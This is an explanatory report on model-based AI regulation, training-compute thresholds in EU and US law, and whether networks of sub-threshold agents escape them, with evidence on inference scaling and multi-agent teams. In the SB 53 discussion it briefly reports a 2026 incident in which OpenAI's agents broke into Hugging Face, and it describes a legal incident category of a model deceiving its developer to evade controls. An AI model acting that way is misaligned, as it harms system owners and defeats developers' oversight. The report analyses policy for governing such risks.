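# Model-based AI regulation and capability distributed across agent networks

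## What are model-based AI rules, and what is an agent network?

Model-based AI regulation attaches legal duties to a trained AI model, whatever products later use it. The main example is the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has rules for general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), which can do many different tasks and fit into many products, and extra rules for GPAI models "with systemic risk". A model falls into this stricter class once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, unless its developer can show that it does not belong there. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the GPAI rules on 2 August 2026, and Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

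An agent network is a set of AI programs that exchange messages, tasks or payments. The programs may run on models from several companies, and together they may do things that none of those models can do alone. Model-based rules can miss these combined abilities. A compute threshold, for example, applies to one model at a time, and every model in a network may fall below it.

### Models, systems and agents

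*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of a model as trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and an architecture, the arrangement in which a computer combines them. It defines an AI system as a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. For example, ChatGPT was a system through which the public used the model GPT-3.5. *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the EU AI Act, makes much the same distinction. It says that models are essential components of systems but need something further, such as a user interface, to become systems.

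The line between an AI model and an AI system is less clear in practice. Sun and colleagues reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model". The distinction can decide who is held responsible for harm. In a Chinese case they describe, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the system's developer rather than the underlying model, because components added around the model had elicited the behaviour.

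Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, also found no common distinction between a model and a system, so they adopted their own. They define the model as the weights (the parameters) and source code, and the system as everything beyond that, including calls to other models. Under these definitions, software that answers a question by calling five models is a system, not a model, however often it calls them.

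An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as code, browsers or payments. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Act does not define the term, and so describes agents by function. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without asking permission for each, changes things in the world (a sent email, an altered database) and adjusts its plan based on the results. A customer-service program that looks up an order, pays the refund and opens a ticket if the payment fails does all of this, while a chatbot that drafts a refund letter does little of it, though both may use the same model. The difference comes from the software around the model, called scaffolding, which consists of its prompts, memory, tools and control loops.

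In its published answers to questions about the Act, the European Commission does not treat agents as a separate category. The rules for AI systems apply to them, and so do the rules for GPAI models when an agent contains one. The Commission adds that its thinking on agents is "only preliminary at this stage".

An orchestrator is software that divides a task among models or agents and combines what they return. The word also refers to the company that runs the software. An agent network may or may not have an orchestrator, and it may have one operator or many.

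A single agent, such as one that ranks job applicants and books interviews, usually involves several parties. The roles in the table come from the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions.

| What | Who stands behind it | Role in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The language model inside the agent | The company that trained it and put it on the market | Provider of a GPAI model |
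| The recruiting agent | The software firm that built it around the model (the integrator) | Provider of an AI system, and "downstream provider" because it integrates a model |
| The agent at work on real applications | The employer | Deployer |

One company can fill all three roles. A person who uses an agent for non-professional purposes fills none of them, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal use. No definition in Article 3 covers an orchestrator or a network, so a company that directs other firms' agents has to be classified under the existing roles.

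### Why lawmakers chose the model

Training compute is the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. According to Heim and Koessler, one NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs about 1.9×10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 5,000 such chips would take ten or eleven weeks to perform 10^25 operations, and somewhat longer in practice, since chips seldom run at full speed. Inference compute is the computation used each time someone runs the trained model.

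Training compute appealed to lawmakers mainly because it roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts unseen data, and better prediction tends to improve performance on tasks. Compute is also easy to calculate, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Heim and Koessler concede that capability tests and direct estimates of risk come closer to what a regulator cares about, but nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists.

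Timing was a major consideration for the EU. Lawmakers reasoned in *Recital 112* that developers allocate computing resources before a run begins, so they can know before training ends whether the model will cross the threshold. They added that early notice matters most for models planned for open release, because safety measures become harder to apply once anyone can download the model.

The rule also singled out a small, rich group of developers. By mid-2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations, from about a dozen developers. Training at that scale costs tens of millions of dollars or more, and in 2024 Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would pass a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend held. A compute threshold therefore leaves out university groups and start-ups without a written exemption. In *Beyond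 Training*, Ansari (2026) thinks the approach is now incomplete but grants that it made sense when a few large laboratories ran a few very long computations and the results defined the frontier.

Each of these advantages has limits. A developer may know exactly how much compute it used to train a model, but outsiders mostly have to guess. When Epoch AI inferred training compute from benchmark scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it also listed 22 models that it could not confidently place above or below the threshold. A model can also fall below the legal threshold and still perform like one above it. Qwen-2.5 72B, one of the models in Epoch AI's accuracy check, took 7.9×10^24 operations to train, which is below the EU threshold, but its test scores suggested 1.5×10^25, which is above it.

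The group of developers may not stay small. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 103 to 306. Cost may also keep out fewer developers than it seems to. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about a tenth of that going to the final runs for its released models. Most of the money went on finding out what works, and a follower who can learn that from the leaders may need only a fraction of the budget.

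Defenders of thresholds know most of this. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as an initial filter for deciding which models to examine, and to choose safeguards based on closer tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds in general as pragmatic compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured.

Ansari's objection is more fundamental because it concerns what happens after training. Current compute thresholds ignore compute used at inference, yet a developer can get more out of a modest model by running it many times on the same problem, letting it reason at length, or placing it in scaffolding with tools and memory. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a system that makes up the difference through repeated inference. These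 figures are illustrative rather than measured, but if they are even roughly right for some tasks, the amount of training behind a model is a poor guide to what a well-built system around it can do.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, tend to assume one very capable system from one developer. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, instead considers the patchwork AGI hypothesis, in which general capability first appears in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. The agents have different skills and tools, and each passes work to whichever agent does it best. A precursor is Eric Drexler's 2019 Comprehensive AI Services model, in which very high capability comes from many services that each do a bounded task and work together.

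Their example is a request for a financial analysis report. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B, which has a search tool, to find market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can execute code, uses the figures to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary, completing an analysis that no single agent could produce alone.

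This shows the mechanism but is weak evidence for anything larger. A developer could give one agent the search tool, the document reader and the code interpreter, and would no longer need four. The hypothesis depends on people having a reason to keep skills in separate agents, and Tomašev and colleagues argue that the main reason is cost. Most tasks don't require a frontier model, so businesses buy cheaper models that are good enough, and a market develops for specialists and for software that routes work among them. Scaffolding also favors separate agents, because software tuned to one field often makes an agent worse at others.

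They also base their argument on the unevenness of individual models, which can reason at doctoral level on one problem and fail on an easier one. Part of this argument is out of date. They cite time horizons of under three hours for most models on software tasks, but by late 2026 the strongest models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As single models improve, a network becomes less likely to reach general capability first. Their cost argument still holds, because a specialist model can still be cheaper to use than a more capable general one.

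Tomašev and colleagues worry most that such capability may arise without a planner. A network that grows piecemeal gives nobody the chance to build in safeguards, which a company would have if it set out to build AGI from modules. Capability might grow slowly as people connect more agents, or jump suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator that sends each task to the right place.

It might even happen without a central orchestrator. Agents can find one another, ask for help directly or buy a missing skill in a market. Shared technical conventions make this easier. The Model Context Protocol standardises how agents connect to tools and data, and Agent2Agent standardises how they communicate. How dense the network becomes depends on how cheaply firms can use agents in place of people. If that stays expensive, the network stays sparse and the risk recedes.

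The result would be hard to recognise. Evaluators can test a single model, but there may be no clear moment when a network becomes AGI. Tomašev and colleagues would look for a group of agents that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. They would still count a network that includes people as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if agents set the goals, coordinate the work, and hire human experts only for narrow jobs or physical errands. They say they are describing a future network, and they propose controlled markets for agents as the main safeguard.

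### Five models and three cases

The legal problem arises as soon as a combination of models can do something dangerous that none of them can do alone, whether or not AGI exists.

Suppose five companies each train a general-purpose model with 8×10^24 operations, about as much as went into Qwen-2.5 72B. Each is a sub-threshold model under the EU's 10^25 threshold. A sixth company, which has trained no models, writes an orchestrator that splits customers' requests among the five models, has them check one another's work and returns a single answer. In this five-model example, the training runs add up to 4×10^25 operations, four times the threshold, but provisions that apply to one model at a time don't count the total. One fair reason not to count it is that models trained on much the same text have much the same knowledge, so we can't tell from the sum how their combination compares with one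 model trained with all 4×10^25 operations.

Who is in charge, and what kind of model does the work, can vary, and three cases need separate treatment:

- **One operator, many copies of a regulated model.** A company runs thousands of agents on a single frontier model that is already over the threshold. The model's developer has duties, and the open point is whether they extend to what the copies do together.
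- **One operator, several parties' sub-threshold models.** This is the five-model example. No model in it is over the threshold, but a regulator can find somebody responsible for the combination, namely the sixth company.
- **Several operators, nobody in charge.** Remove the sixth company and let each of the five put its own agent on the open internet, where the agents find one another and trade tasks. Every agent has an operator. The combination has none.

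Real systems will often be mixtures. An orchestrator might send routine steps to cheap models and hard ones to a frontier model, so duties on the frontier model's developer would already bear on the steps that matter most. Such arrangements support the view that oversight of frontier models covers most of the problem. How far that view holds depends on whether a combination without any frontier model can become dangerous, and on whether a developer can see what its model contributes to a task that other firms' software has split up. The legal question is which of the three cases current rules cover, and which parties they regulate.

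## Which laws use a model's training compute, and what do they count?

As of December 2026, the training-compute thresholds that carry serious legal duties are 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California. New York and Illinois have passed laws modeled on California's, while Congress has drafts but has not passed a law. For the five-model example, the counting rules matter more than the thresholds because they determine whose operations are included in the total and when counting stops.

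### The EU's thresholds: 10^25 and 10^23

The EU AI Act uses training compute as evidence of a model's capabilities, not as the legal test itself. Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 51*, a GPAI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities.

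Because the definition compares each model with the best of its time, the standard rises as the field advances. The Commission can also change the compute threshold through secondary legislation to keep up with better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that month's amendments to the Act, still sets it at 10^25.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain most of the practical detail. They don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

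The guidelines add a much lower threshold. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from text. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large data set. But a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it took 10^24 operations to train, and a model below 10^23 is general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks well.

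A developer's obligations depend heavily on which threshold its model has passed. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content as the Article 53 duties for every GPAI model, though developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, continuously assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that the open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

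The stricter duties can begin before a model exists. Developers should estimate a model's total training compute before pre-training, the long first run that builds its general abilities. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, they have two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how they reached it. Otherwise, they must still track their compute for as long as they keep developing the model.

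A developer can contest the classification when it notifies, for example by submitting benchmark results or forecasts that suggest the model will be less capable than the most advanced ones. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on safeguards to contest the classification, because the Commission considers a highly capable model to pose systemic risk even with good filters. In the Commission's view, the filters count only towards the duty to reduce that risk.

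The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the list, which begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the training compute. In a 2024 set of questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the Commission wrote that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". So it had already considered that the software around a smaller model could make it dangerous. But Article 51 has no procedure for designating a combination of models, and the extra duties for a designated model would begin only once the Commission had informed its developer.

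### What goes into the EU total

Article 51 refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. Under Recital 111 of the Act, this includes activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data (text that a model writes for use in training) and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). If a developer spends 8×10^24 operations on pre-training, 10^24 on synthetic data and 1.5×10^24 on fine-tuning, the total is 1.05×10^25, which exceeds the threshold even though no single step does.

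Inference compute therefore counts toward the total when a model generates text that goes into training, but not when it answers a customer.

The Commission also reads "model" broadly. It treats a model's life as beginning when the large pre-training run starts, and everything the same developer later does to it as part of that model, even after release. A developer therefore cannot reset the compute count by renaming an updated version. One consequence, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), is that smaller versions made from a large model still count as GPAI models if the large one did.

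Under a different rule, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a GPAI model in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 8×10^24 operations, a third is about 2.7×10^24. At the rate Heim and Koessler give for an A100 chip, 1,000 chips would need 14 weeks to perform that many operations, which is far more compute than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

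The one-third rule counts only training compute. A company that builds scaffolding around a model may greatly change what the model can do, but it uses no training compute, so this rule never makes it a model provider. This is true of the sixth company in the five-model example.

### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (the law's near-equivalent of a GPAI model) trained using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer.

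Unlike the EU's threshold, California's is part of the definition, so a developer above it cannot avoid it by arguing that its model is harmless, and no official can designate a model below it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), draws the same contrast, noting that EU thresholds are lower and that the EU can also designate smaller models directly. California's legislators wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

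SB 53 has no one-third rule either. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the 10^26 test. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 9×10^25 operations to train and uses another 2×10^25 to train it further. The resulting model took 1.1×10^26 operations in total, so it looks like a frontier model. But on a literal reading the company is not a frontier developer, because it used only 2×10^25 operations itself. A court might read the definitions together and decide otherwise.

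According to an Assembly analysis, an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would also have covered any model that someone made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

SB 53 has two levels of duty:

- **Every frontier developer** must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger.
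- **Large frontier developers**, whose annual revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeds $500 million, must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their own models internally.

New York and Illinois followed with laws that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $100 million in compute costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to changes that brought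 it closer to SB 53. CSIS points out that both the RAISE Act and SB 53 place duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have bound companies that rent out computing power.

### Federal proposals

No federal statute sets a compute threshold. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the government any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

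The main proposal in Congress's 2026 debate was the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes that they sought comments before formally introducing it. The draft would require safety reports and outside audits from large frontier developers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* defines "large" as having more than $500 million in revenue, the same threshold as California's. The draft would also override certain state laws on AI.

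Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed a lower compute threshold in the same month. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives the same figures. The company wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year, and says a capability threshold may make sense later because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

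The spending test matters because it can cover a company that trains very large models before it sells much. But the spending and revenue tests together would exempt a small firm with a highly capable model, whatever its training compute. The EU's 10^25 presumption has no such exemption.

### Claude models below 10^26

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, and many considerably less (Kaplan 2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier when they came out. Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. The paper also includes the company's record of how well its models predict text.

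The figure is comparable with the Californian threshold because both include reinforcement learning. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), relayed a clarification in *backslashN's Shortform* from Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figure includes it, and SB 53 counts it too. So by the law's method, most of the year's Claude models fall outside the definition of a frontier model.

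Anthropic itself is probably still a frontier developer under California's law. Kaplan wrote "most", and in the same LessWrong thread Vladimir Nesov guessed that the largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, used more than 10^26 operations, while several of the Opus models used less. If this outsider's guess is right, Anthropic's duties attach only to its largest models, and it would owe California no transparency report for an Opus model below the threshold, however widely people used it.

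The 10^26 rule still catches the strongest models, which a defender could argue are the ones that matter, but only while they are also the largest. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms rather than more compute. If that continues, a model of any given ability will need less compute each year, and more capable models will fall below a fixed threshold. This would happen even if compute and risk were closely correlated at any one moment.

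McCandlish also argued that the 10^26 threshold had already excluded a serious case, the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The threshold may not be the only reason the incident was excluded. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in SB 53 require death, bodily injury or harm on the law's catastrophic scale, which starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. A break-in that exposed data could fall outside all four even if the model's training had used far more than 10^26 operations.

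According to IT之家, McCandlish expects a 10^25 threshold to cover more Claude models and perhaps to burden Anthropic more than its rivals, since the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He considers that reasonable. If he is right, some Claude models lie between 10^25 and 10^26, a range in which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk but California law does not class it as a frontier model.

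California can still change its definition. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend updates. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026), the governor's office announced plans for mandatory safety standards and oversight.

### The five-model example under each rule

The table compares the five models, each trained using 8×10^24 operations, with each rule. The last column is only arithmetic, because none of these rules uses the models' combined training compute.

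| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Threshold | One model | All five added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU criterion for a GPAI model | In use, in non-binding guidelines | 10^23 | 80 times the threshold | 400 times |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | In force | 10^25 | 80 per cent of it | 4 times |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | 8 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | 10^26 | 8 per cent | 40 per cent |
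| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | 10^25 | 80 per cent | 4 times |

In the EU, all five developers must produce documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary, subject to the open-source exemption, and none is presumed to have the systemic-risk duties. In California, none is a frontier developer. The sixth company has not trained a model, so no compute rule applies to it anywhere, though the EU's rules for AI systems may still apply to its product.

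Adding up the training compute of every model in the network would put it over Europe's threshold of 10^25 but not California's threshold of 10^26. At 8×10^24 each, two models total 1.6×10^25, but it would take 13 to pass 10^26. California's legislators would also have to lower the threshold to cover this network.

Even if a single company had trained all five models, the Commission would count their compute separately, because it traces each model back to its own large pre-training run. California counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, so that a company can't get under $500 million by dividing itself into subsidiaries. It has no such rule for compute. Deliberate splitting raises further questions, but the five developers in the example each simply trained a mid-sized model.

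Two provisions come closer to covering models in combination. SB 53 defines deployment to include making a frontier model available for "combination with other software", and excludes harm from such a combination if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm. The law applies only if the combination contains a frontier model, and in the case considered here it contains none. Anthropic's framework would require a risk report every six months covering capabilities across all the models a developer deploys. No compute threshold considers a company's models together in this way, but the report would not cover other companies' models, and it would be required only once the developer has a model above 10^25.

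The European Commission's power to designate smaller models is more promising, but it suits this case poorly. If the sixth company's orchestrator turned out to be dangerous, the Commission could designate one of the five models, perhaps on the ground that scaffolding had made it risky. The heavier duties would then fall on that model's developer, which may not know the orchestrator exists, and the sixth company could switch to another model.

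None of these rules count inference on finished models, an omission for which Ansari criticises compute thresholds. Ansari's own table marks inference as unaddressed in the EU presumption, the revoked executive order and the United Kingdom's non-statutory code of practice for frontier AI. SB 53 is not in that table, but it does not count inference either, because its list of what to count ends with modifications to the model. The sixth company could use 10^26 operations to run its five models on a single problem, more than ten times the compute used to train any of them, and no figure in this report's table would change. Ansari adds that even Erben and colleagues, who give the most technically detailed defence of the EU threshold, limit their method to training and treat enforcement at the inference stage as an open problem.

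## How much capability does orchestration add to the models it uses?

Ansari objects to compute thresholds because repeated inference and good scaffolding can make up for modest training. If that is right, the sixth company in the five-model example might be able to do much more than any of its five models can alone.

People often confuse two claims when they discuss how far such a company could get. There is good evidence that more computation and more agents improve a frontier model's results, though it is much stronger for computation than for agents. The evidence that several weaker models can jointly match a frontier model is thin.

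### How software gets more out of a trained model

Tools let a model do things it does badly on its own. A calculator does its arithmetic, a search engine supplies recent facts, and a code interpreter lets it run a program and see whether it works.

**Memory** helps because a model can only read a limited amount of text at once. Scaffolding can save notes or replace earlier steps with a summary, so the agent can keep working when its full history would exceed that limit.

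**Repeated attempts** help most when a test or proof checker can identify a correct answer. A model that solves a problem one time in five has about an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, but this helps much less if a person has to guess which of the ten answers is right.

**Division of labour** gives parts of a job to different agents, which can work at the same time. **Routing** sends each question to the model best at answering it. *SciOrch* (2026), for example, found that Claude Sonnet 4 did best on astronomy questions, o4-mini on physics and Gemini 3 Pro on life science.

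Nearly all of this uses inference compute, and a **larger run-time budget** lets an agent do more of all of it.

### The 2023 estimates

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to put these gains on one scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They used published results on a range of "post-training enhancements" to estimate how much more training compute the unenhanced model would have needed to do equally well. If a model trained with compute C performs as well after enhancement as an unenhanced model trained with compute C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

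Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. In another case, a separate verifier rated 100 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and selected the best, which gave a gain above 26. Any extra training typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original run, but the verifier method made each answer about 200 times as expensive to generate.

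A gain of 5 would make a model trained with 8×10^24 operations perform as well as one trained with 4×10^25, four times the EU threshold, but only on the task in question. Davidson and colleagues stress that extra training tends to help across the board, whereas a calculator helps with arithmetic. They ran no experiments of their own, had little confidence in any single estimate, and did not know how far the gains add up when a developer combines several methods. Developers have since trained step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so a current model's ordinary test score already includes part of the gains estimated in 2023.

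### What a larger budget buys

The best recent measurements are of the effect of run-time budgets, and come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that an agent may read and write during a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* instead treats a model's capability as a curve that depends on the cap.

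For 211 software tasks from METR, an independent evaluator, and 78 of its own cybersecurity puzzles, the institute compared the fewest tokens with which any model had succeeded with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship was a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times the tokens. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure may only mean that the agent ran out of tokens.

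AISI reports the effect as a time horizon, which is how long a task can take a person before the model's chance of completing it falls to 80 per cent. On the cybersecurity puzzles, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the strongest models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Models solved around 8 per cent of the puzzles only with 10 million tokens or more. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

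A low token cap also makes models appear to improve more slowly than they do. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that the frontier time horizon on its puzzles doubled every 4.7 months. For models released in the year before AISI published the study, the trend is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

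One reason for caution is that AISI has tested the link between human time and tokens only in software and cybersecurity. Individual tasks also vary widely around the trend, and the comparison can't include tasks that no model solved. Newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test suite.

The gains are much more uneven outside cybersecurity. In the institute's technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs they learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that it had been saved.

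| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
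| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the starting budgets were already large. With a starting budget of 1 million tokens, AISI puts the improvement from a tenfold increase at about 25 per cent. HealthBench scores, by contrast, do seem to level off early. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, by running code or trying an exploit, and little where feedback is weak.

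The averages hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on just 12 problems. The scoring is also generous because a run counts as a success if any of its submissions was right. That is a fair measure for an attacker, who can see whether a break-in worked, but a poor one for a patient who receives several diagnoses. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission, results fell on most benchmarks. However, they used simple, general methods, so a developer who tuned its software to one task could well do better.

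A token budget can go into one long run or several short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and all four kept improving across the whole range. It measured performance on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means winning ten games for each one lost. Making ten times as many independent attempts gains exactly 400 points, because the best of the larger batch beats the best of the smaller one ten times out of eleven. Past a certain point, which varied by system and task, a longer run brought no advantage over separate attempts. Extra tokens keep helping, but each further gain of similar size takes about ten times as many as the one before.

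### Do teams of agents beat one agent with the same budget?

A team of agents usually uses more compute than one agent, so a team's better score may come entirely from the extra compute. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to isolate the effect of teamwork by giving every arrangement the same tools, prompts and total budget.

The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In the others, agents reported to an orchestrator, debated as equals, or did both. Testing nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in these five arrangements on four benchmarks gave 180 configurations. A later version of the paper added two software benchmarks, which brought the total to 260.

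The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, a single agent scored 34.9 per cent and a team with an orchestrator scored 63.1 per cent, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent. The team could divide the work, with one agent reading regulatory news, another reading company filings and a third looking at operations. On a planning test set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Each step depended on the one before, and teams used their budget on agents that looked up recipes or checked an inventory every agent could already see. Across all benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3 per cent.

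Kim and colleagues also report that teams of unconnected agents "amplify" errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. The rate of wrong final results rose far less, to between 1.1 and 1.3 times that of a single agent.

Kim and colleagues' best-known finding is that once a single agent solves more than about 45 per cent of a task set, adding agents tends to hurt performance. The 45 per cent threshold is uncertain because it is the ratio of two regression coefficients, and the confidence interval for the numerator, the coefficient for the number of agents, includes zero. The term that expresses the threshold also weakens when the analysis accounts for similarity among results on the same benchmark, and they then call it a directional pattern. However, the rule fitted 15 of the 16 model-benchmark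 pairs in the two software tests.

The bigger problem for a regulator is that the token budgets were so small. Kim and colleagues gave each trial an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens, which a team had to share. AISI's cap of 50 million tokens is about ten thousand times as large, though the figures aren't directly comparable because AISI also counts text that the model reads. An experiment on such small budgets shows that teamwork has overhead, but not what a team can do when its operator is willing to pay for all its members to work at length.

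Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies, including this one, covering 516 multi-agent configurations. The analysis separates three possible benefits of a multi-agent system: more independent samples, more thinking by one agent, and communication between agents. Many papers compare a team of agents with a single quick answer from one model, which doesn't separate these effects.

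Many of the verdicts depended on what the teams were compared with. In 123 cases a team had beaten a single answer, but in 53 of those the advantage vanished when the single model could also answer several times and take a vote. In one of the nine studies, for example, a single run scored 67.0 per cent averaged over 14 pairs of model and benchmark, a debate among five agents scored 71.5 per cent, and a simple vote over the five agents' first answers, before any debate, scored 74.7 per cent. Against baselines that used repeated samples or a matched budget, the teams were on average 4.2 percentage points worse.

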